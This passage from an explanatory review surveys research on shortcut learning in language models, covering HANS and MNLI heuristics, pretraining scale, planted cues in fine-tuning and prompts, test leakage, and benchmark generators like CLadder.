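But defaults are useful when the text leaves something open, and the examples in HANS do not. "The doctor saw the lawyer" contains enough information to reject "The lawyer saw the doctor" as an entailment, so a model that answers "entailment" is ignoring some of that information. The argument also doesn't justify every correlation. In SNLI, the word "cat" is associated with contradictions because of how workers wrote their hypotheses, and that association doesn't help a model outside the dataset.

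As alternatives to balancing, Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest giving models more context, letting them decline to answer when the context is insufficient, and replacing large-scale fine-tuning with a few solved examples or none. The last change would give a model far less opportunity to learn one dataset's cues, but it may not be enough. Reif and Schwartz cite work from 2021 and 2022 in which dataset biases still affected models that had seen only a few examples.

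## Larger pretrained models and the same tests

More pretraining changes what a model has learned before fine-tuning, the stage at which added or reweighted counterexamples have their effect. Larger models have mostly done better than BERT on the tests that exposed its shortcuts, but the gains are uneven. Nearly all the published scores are for models released in 2024 or earlier.

### Learning a feature and preferring it

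More pretraining could teach a model grammatical features it lacked. It could also make the model more likely to rely on those features when a superficial cue fits the training data equally well. To separate the two effects, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch in *Learning Which Features Matter*, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and books. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

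They fine-tuned every model on 20 artificial tasks, each pairing one of four grammatical features with one of five surface features. In one task, every training sentence labeled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences labeled 0 have neither. Either feature alone therefore predicts the training labels perfectly. In the test sentences, the two features always predict different labels and the grammatical feature gives the correct one, which makes this a reversed test for the surface feature.

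The score is the correlation between the model's answers and the grammatical labels. It is 1 for a model that always follows the grammar and −1 for one that always follows the surface feature. If the two labels are equally common and the errors are split evenly between them, the score equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so a model that follows the grammar three quarters of the time scores 0.5.

As a control, Warstadt and colleagues trained the models on each feature alone. Most models learned to recognise nearly all the features in sentences from new templates. The exceptions were models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, which had trouble recognising adjectives and distinguishing the structure of "Sue is eager to sleep" from that of "Sue is likely to sleep".

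The models needed far more pretraining to prefer the grammatical features. When a grammatical rule and a surface rule both fit the training data, only RoBERTa-base chose the grammatical one with any regularity, and it still often chose the surface one. The researchers then replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule.

| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
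|---|---|
| 1 million | shift still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | already under way at 0% |

The preference also depended on the cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without counterexamples, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. In the task that paired capitalisation with irregular past-tense verbs, RoBERTa-base needed ten counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences before it classified sentences by their verbs instead of their capitalisation.

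Warstadt and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of long pretraining comes from learning which features matter, since the models could learn the features themselves much earlier. Another possible explanation is that long pretraining makes grammar easier to extract, because Lovering and colleagues found that BERT tends to use whichever feature is easier to extract. The control used by Warstadt and colleagues doesn't rule this out, since it shows that a model can learn a feature from thousands of clear examples but doesn't measure how easily. Their comparison at 30 billion words also uses only one model, which was trained on news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia.

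### Generative models fine-tuned on MNLI

Of the ten cues that Ravuru and Srivastava tested, RoBERTa used six and BERT used nine, which fits this trend. If the trend continued, models with billions of weights should do very well on HANS after the same fine-tuning. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two such models from 2024 on a small part of MNLI. The table compares their results with earlier ones for BERT (McCoy and colleagues) and RoBERTa (Reif and Schwartz).

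| Model | Training data | MNLI | HANS entailments | HANS non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | all of MNLI | 84% | 97% | 12% |
| RoBERTa-large | all of MNLI | 90.4% | 99.8% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | part of MNLI | 92.0% | 99.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | part of MNLI | 92.8% | 99.2% | 45.1% |

Llama 3.1 has about 70 times as many weights as BERT-base and does much better on the non-entailments, but it does worse than the far smaller RoBERTa-large. The amount of fine-tuning data may explain this, because models learn not to rely on word overlap from rare counterexamples, and a small part of MNLI contains very few of them. Gao and colleagues also trained only a small set of added weights. The table therefore can't isolate the effect of size, but it shows that a model can score above 92% on MNLI and still get most of the HANS non-entailments wrong.

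They also put a written statement of the intended principle in front of every training example. This hardly helped, as accuracy on the non-entailments rose to 42.3% for Llama and fell to 43.4% for Qwen. A method that also trained the models against a misleading principle reached 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen.

An arithmetic task from the same paper shows why a larger model doesn't automatically find the intended rule. Llama 3.1 was given 200 training examples with two numbers and an answer, where the first number was always 2 less than the answer and the second always 2 more. A model could therefore get every example right by adding 2 to the first number or by subtracting 2 from the second, and the training data gave no way to tell which rule the researchers meant. For 17 and 5, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. Llama used the first rule in 65.3% of the test items and the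 second in 34.7%.

Fine-tuning data increasingly comes from other models, which could strengthen cues. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) had a Llama 2 model write 1.8 million new MNLI-style pairs. They then took other Llama 2 models, already trained on 0 to 391,722 real pairs, and trained them on samples of up to 73,080 of the new pairs.

Full word overlap was more than twice as common among the generated entailments as among the real ones (3.9% compared with 1.6%), but it was hardly a more reliable sign of entailment. By Zhang and Pavlick's counts, 92% of the generated pairs with full overlap were entailments, compared with 90% of the real ones. Training on the generated pairs usually gave worse HANS scores than training on the same number of real pairs, but it did not consistently lower a model's score below its starting point. When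 Zhang and Pavlick selected generated pairs so that full overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on the lexical overlap non-entailments fell towards zero. Llama 2 could therefore still learn the shortcut, but the ordinary generated data did not make it rely on the shortcut much more.

### Cues of style and topic

HANS tests one family of cues. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted several others in reviews and online comments, then fine-tuned BERT and three Llama models on the altered texts. In the simplest case, they added the word "honestly" to none of the one-star reviews, to 25%, 50% and 75% of the two-, three- and four-star reviews, and to every five-star review. The anti-biased test reversed these percentages.

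For less obvious cues, the researchers began positive reviews with a sentence naming a country and negative ones with a sentence naming a city, using different places in training and testing. They also had a language model rewrite texts in formal or casual English, or in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway. Finally, they joined reviews of how a beer feels in the mouth to reviews of its smell, with matching ratings in training and mismatched ratings in the test. The table shows how many F1 points each model lost on the anti-biased tests.

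| Cue and dataset | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly", Yelp reviews | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Country or city, Yelp reviews | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Formal or casual, emotions | 49.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway, emotions | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Opinion of the smell, beer reviews | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |
| Average over all 12 tests | 32.7 | 11.3 | 16.3 | 15.2 |

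On average, the Llama models lost at most about half as many points as BERT, but they all lost more than 30 points when writing style predicted the emotion. Model size made no clear difference within the Llama family. One drop was not statistically significant even though it was 56.2 points, so the results must have varied widely between training runs.

Some of the smaller drops are less impressive than they look. When the cue was "honestly" in the Yelp reviews, Llama 2 7B scored only 51.4 on the test where the cue still worked, compared with BERT's 62.5, so it may have learned both the cue and the task less well. Rewriting the texts can also change their meaning, and Zhou and colleagues accept that this may have happened with some of the middling reviews.

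### Cues in the prompt

A prompted model has no task training set of its own, so any cue it uses must come from pretraining, later general training (which may include NLI data), or the prompt. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) studied cues in the prompt, using GPT-2 and Meta's OPT models. Their prompts contained four solved examples. They added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one label, then added the same text to test items with a different label.

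They report that larger models rely more on the planted cue. The comparison is weak evidence for GPT-2, because the smaller version already scored about 50% on two-label tasks, which is chance level, so the cue could hardly lower its accuracy. OPT's averages over the four datasets are more informative.

| Model | Original accuracy | Drop with the planted word | Drop with the planted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
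| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 | 32.9 |

The planted sentence causes a large drop, but the drop is nearly constant across model sizes. On one of the four datasets, the largest model lost the least. The evidence that larger models do worse therefore comes mostly from the results with the planted word, and mostly from one model.

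The controls support the claim that the models were using the cue. Adding the cue to the solved examples alone changed the OPT models' accuracy by less than 5 points, and adding it to the test items alone changed it by less than 4. A model could also pick up the cue from a single example. In prompts with eight examples, adding the cue to one lowered accuracy more than adding it to four.

### Prompted models on HANS and PAWS

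In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assembled the Shortcut Suite, which includes 3,000 HANS pairs for each of the three heuristics. They tested eight models on these pairs with no solved examples, with three examples from MNLI, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows accuracy for five of the models, averaged over the three heuristics, with entailments first and non-entailments second.

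| Model | No examples | Three examples | Step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.4% / 84.5% | 94.0% / 87.5% | 96.0% / 85.1% |
| Gemini-Pro | 82.6% / 64.5% | 95.0% / 53.4% | 69.6% / 69.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65.2% / 60.8% | 93.8% / 23.8% | 73.1% / 57.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 98.2% / 16.3% | 92.4% / 24.3% | 55.4% / 57.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 68.8% / 43.1% | 99.8% / 2.8% | 72.0% / 46.6% |

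GPT-4 did far better than any fine-tuned BERT. Without examples, it got all of the lexical overlap non-entailments right, but only 73.5% for subsequences. Llama 2 70B, given three examples, answered "entailment" to nearly everything, as BERT had.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning makes models rely less on shortcuts. For Llama 2 13B, it raised accuracy on the non-entailments by 41 points but lowered accuracy on the entailments by 43, leaving the average of the two at about 57%. The model had stopped answering "entailment" by default but was no better at telling the two labels apart. They also conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, which holds for the Llama 2 models with three examples but not across the whole table, where GPT-4 does best.

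Other tests in the suite were harder for GPT-4. Its accuracy on MNLI fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when the researchers added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, and it answered "contradiction" more often. Part of this drop probably comes from the odd wording, because phrases like "red is red", which contain no negation, also lowered its accuracy, to 67.4%.

In paraphrase detection, GPT-4 scored 73.7% on QQP and 64.2% on PAWS, while BERT fell from 90.5% to 33.5%. GPT-4's drop was smaller partly because it started lower. Unlike BERT, it had not been fine-tuned on QQP to learn what the annotators count as the same question.

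There seem to be no published HANS or PAWS scores for the strongest models of 2026. The weaknesses of Llama 2 or even GPT-4 don't predict how those models would do.

### Test leakage

Even if such scores existed, they would be hard to interpret. HANS and PAWS have been public since 2019, and developers pretrain language models on huge collections of web text. A model's training data may therefore include the test items and their answers, a problem known as test leakage or contamination. BERT scored 100% on HANS after training on other pairs from the same thirty templates. A perfect score from a model with unknown training data could mean that the model understands the sentences or only that it has learned the templates. A low score is easier to interpret, because leakage would normally raise it.

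Leakage of test data into pretraining is difficult to measure. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word in each test item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. On tasks with two sentences, the model gave the exact word 43% to 70% of the time, but the hidden word often appeared in the other sentence, so the model could have copied it instead of recalling it from training. When they excluded such words, the figure fell to between 23% and 35%.

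Because the pretraining data of the OLMo models is public, researchers could search it for copies of test text by matching sequences of 13 words. They found 21% of MNLI's premises and over 70% of those in the first two rounds of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. Pretraining data can evidently contain much of the text behind a test without containing the test itself, although a search for exact sequences misses reworded copies.

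To find out whether memory or cues helped the models more, they removed all nouns from the test items and calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept:

R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. Seven large language models that answered directly kept between 36% and 70% on MNLI and between 14% and 29% on ANLI. The versions of OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion weights kept almost the same share on MNLI, 68% and 70%. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both tasks, with 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but that result comes from just 400 items per task.

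Cues explain this pattern better than memorization does, because ANLI's writers had to fool a model and so had fewer chances to leave cues. Memorization is a weak explanation because more of ANLI's source text was in the pretraining data.

### Fresh items and old generators

Writing new items is the surest protection against leakage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368, using sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two language models that were not part of the test wrote most of the hypotheses. They followed MNLI's original instructions for 168 items, and instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions, for 148. The other 52 items paired older and newer versions of the same sentence. Volunteers labelled every item without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items on which all labels agreed.

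When the researchers removed nouns, all eight language models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the items without cues. The pattern reversed when they removed function words, which include most of the cue words. The models could not have memorised these items, so they must have been using cues.

This is good evidence that large models in late 2026 can use the old cues without fine-tuning on MNLI, but weaker evidence that they rely on them when they see the whole sentence. Removing the nouns takes away most of what a reader needs, so a sensible guesser would use whatever was left. Hypothesis-only baselines have the same limitation.

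New test questions offer less protection against shortcuts when an old program generates them. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, studied CLadder, a public program from 2023 that generates yes/no questions about cause and effect. Each question describes which variables influence which and gives some probabilities. They generated 9,866 new questions, but these followed the program's old patterns. For instance, comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many questions about whether a treatment raises the chance of an outcome.

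A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, scored 87% using only surface features of the text. Four open models that had scored between 52% and 64% all scored above 80% after fine-tuning on 2,000 generated questions. A model whose pretraining data included older CLadder questions could therefore do well on new ones without having memorised them.

Removing the description of how the variables are connected lowered the accuracy of five frontier models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance without probabilities needed for the answer. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question took GPT-5.2 from always answering it correctly to almost never.

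Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned the program's patterns from leaked questions. The models' scores of around 50% on CounterBench, a similar test from another source, seem to support this. But the random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the two tests must share cues that the frontier models were not using. This makes it less likely that those models had learned the same shortcuts as the forest. The experiments cast serious doubt on CLadder as a test of causal reasoning, but they don't show how the models answer complete questions.

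### Whether scale solves the problem

The evidence that scale helps is strongest for the cues that researchers already know about. GPT-4 handled the swapped subjects and objects that BERT got wrong, without fine-tuning. Leakage may have helped, since HANS had been public for years. But a model that had memorised HANS should also have done well on the subsequence pairs, and GPT-4 got more than a quarter of the non-entailments among them wrong.

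The opposing view is that a more capable model can also detect subtler cues, for which nobody has built a test. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is one reason Llama 3 resisted some planted words better than Llama 2 7B but was more easily misled by an author's style. The results fit this view, but ordinary variation between models could also explain them, and researchers planted all of these cues at an artificial strength.

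Both views could be right. In the linear model that Alavi analyses, two cues that are each right 85% of the time can together outweigh a real feature that is right 95% of the time, because their combined log-odds are 3.47 and the feature's are 2.94. If better pretraining makes the real feature right 99% of the time, its log-odds rise to 4.60, which is enough to outweigh two such cues but not three.

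With two cues, the improved classifier would pass a test that reversed both, even though each cue had the same weight as before. Comparing its probabilities on the same items with and without a cue, as Ravuru and Srivastava did for BERT, would reveal the unchanged weights.
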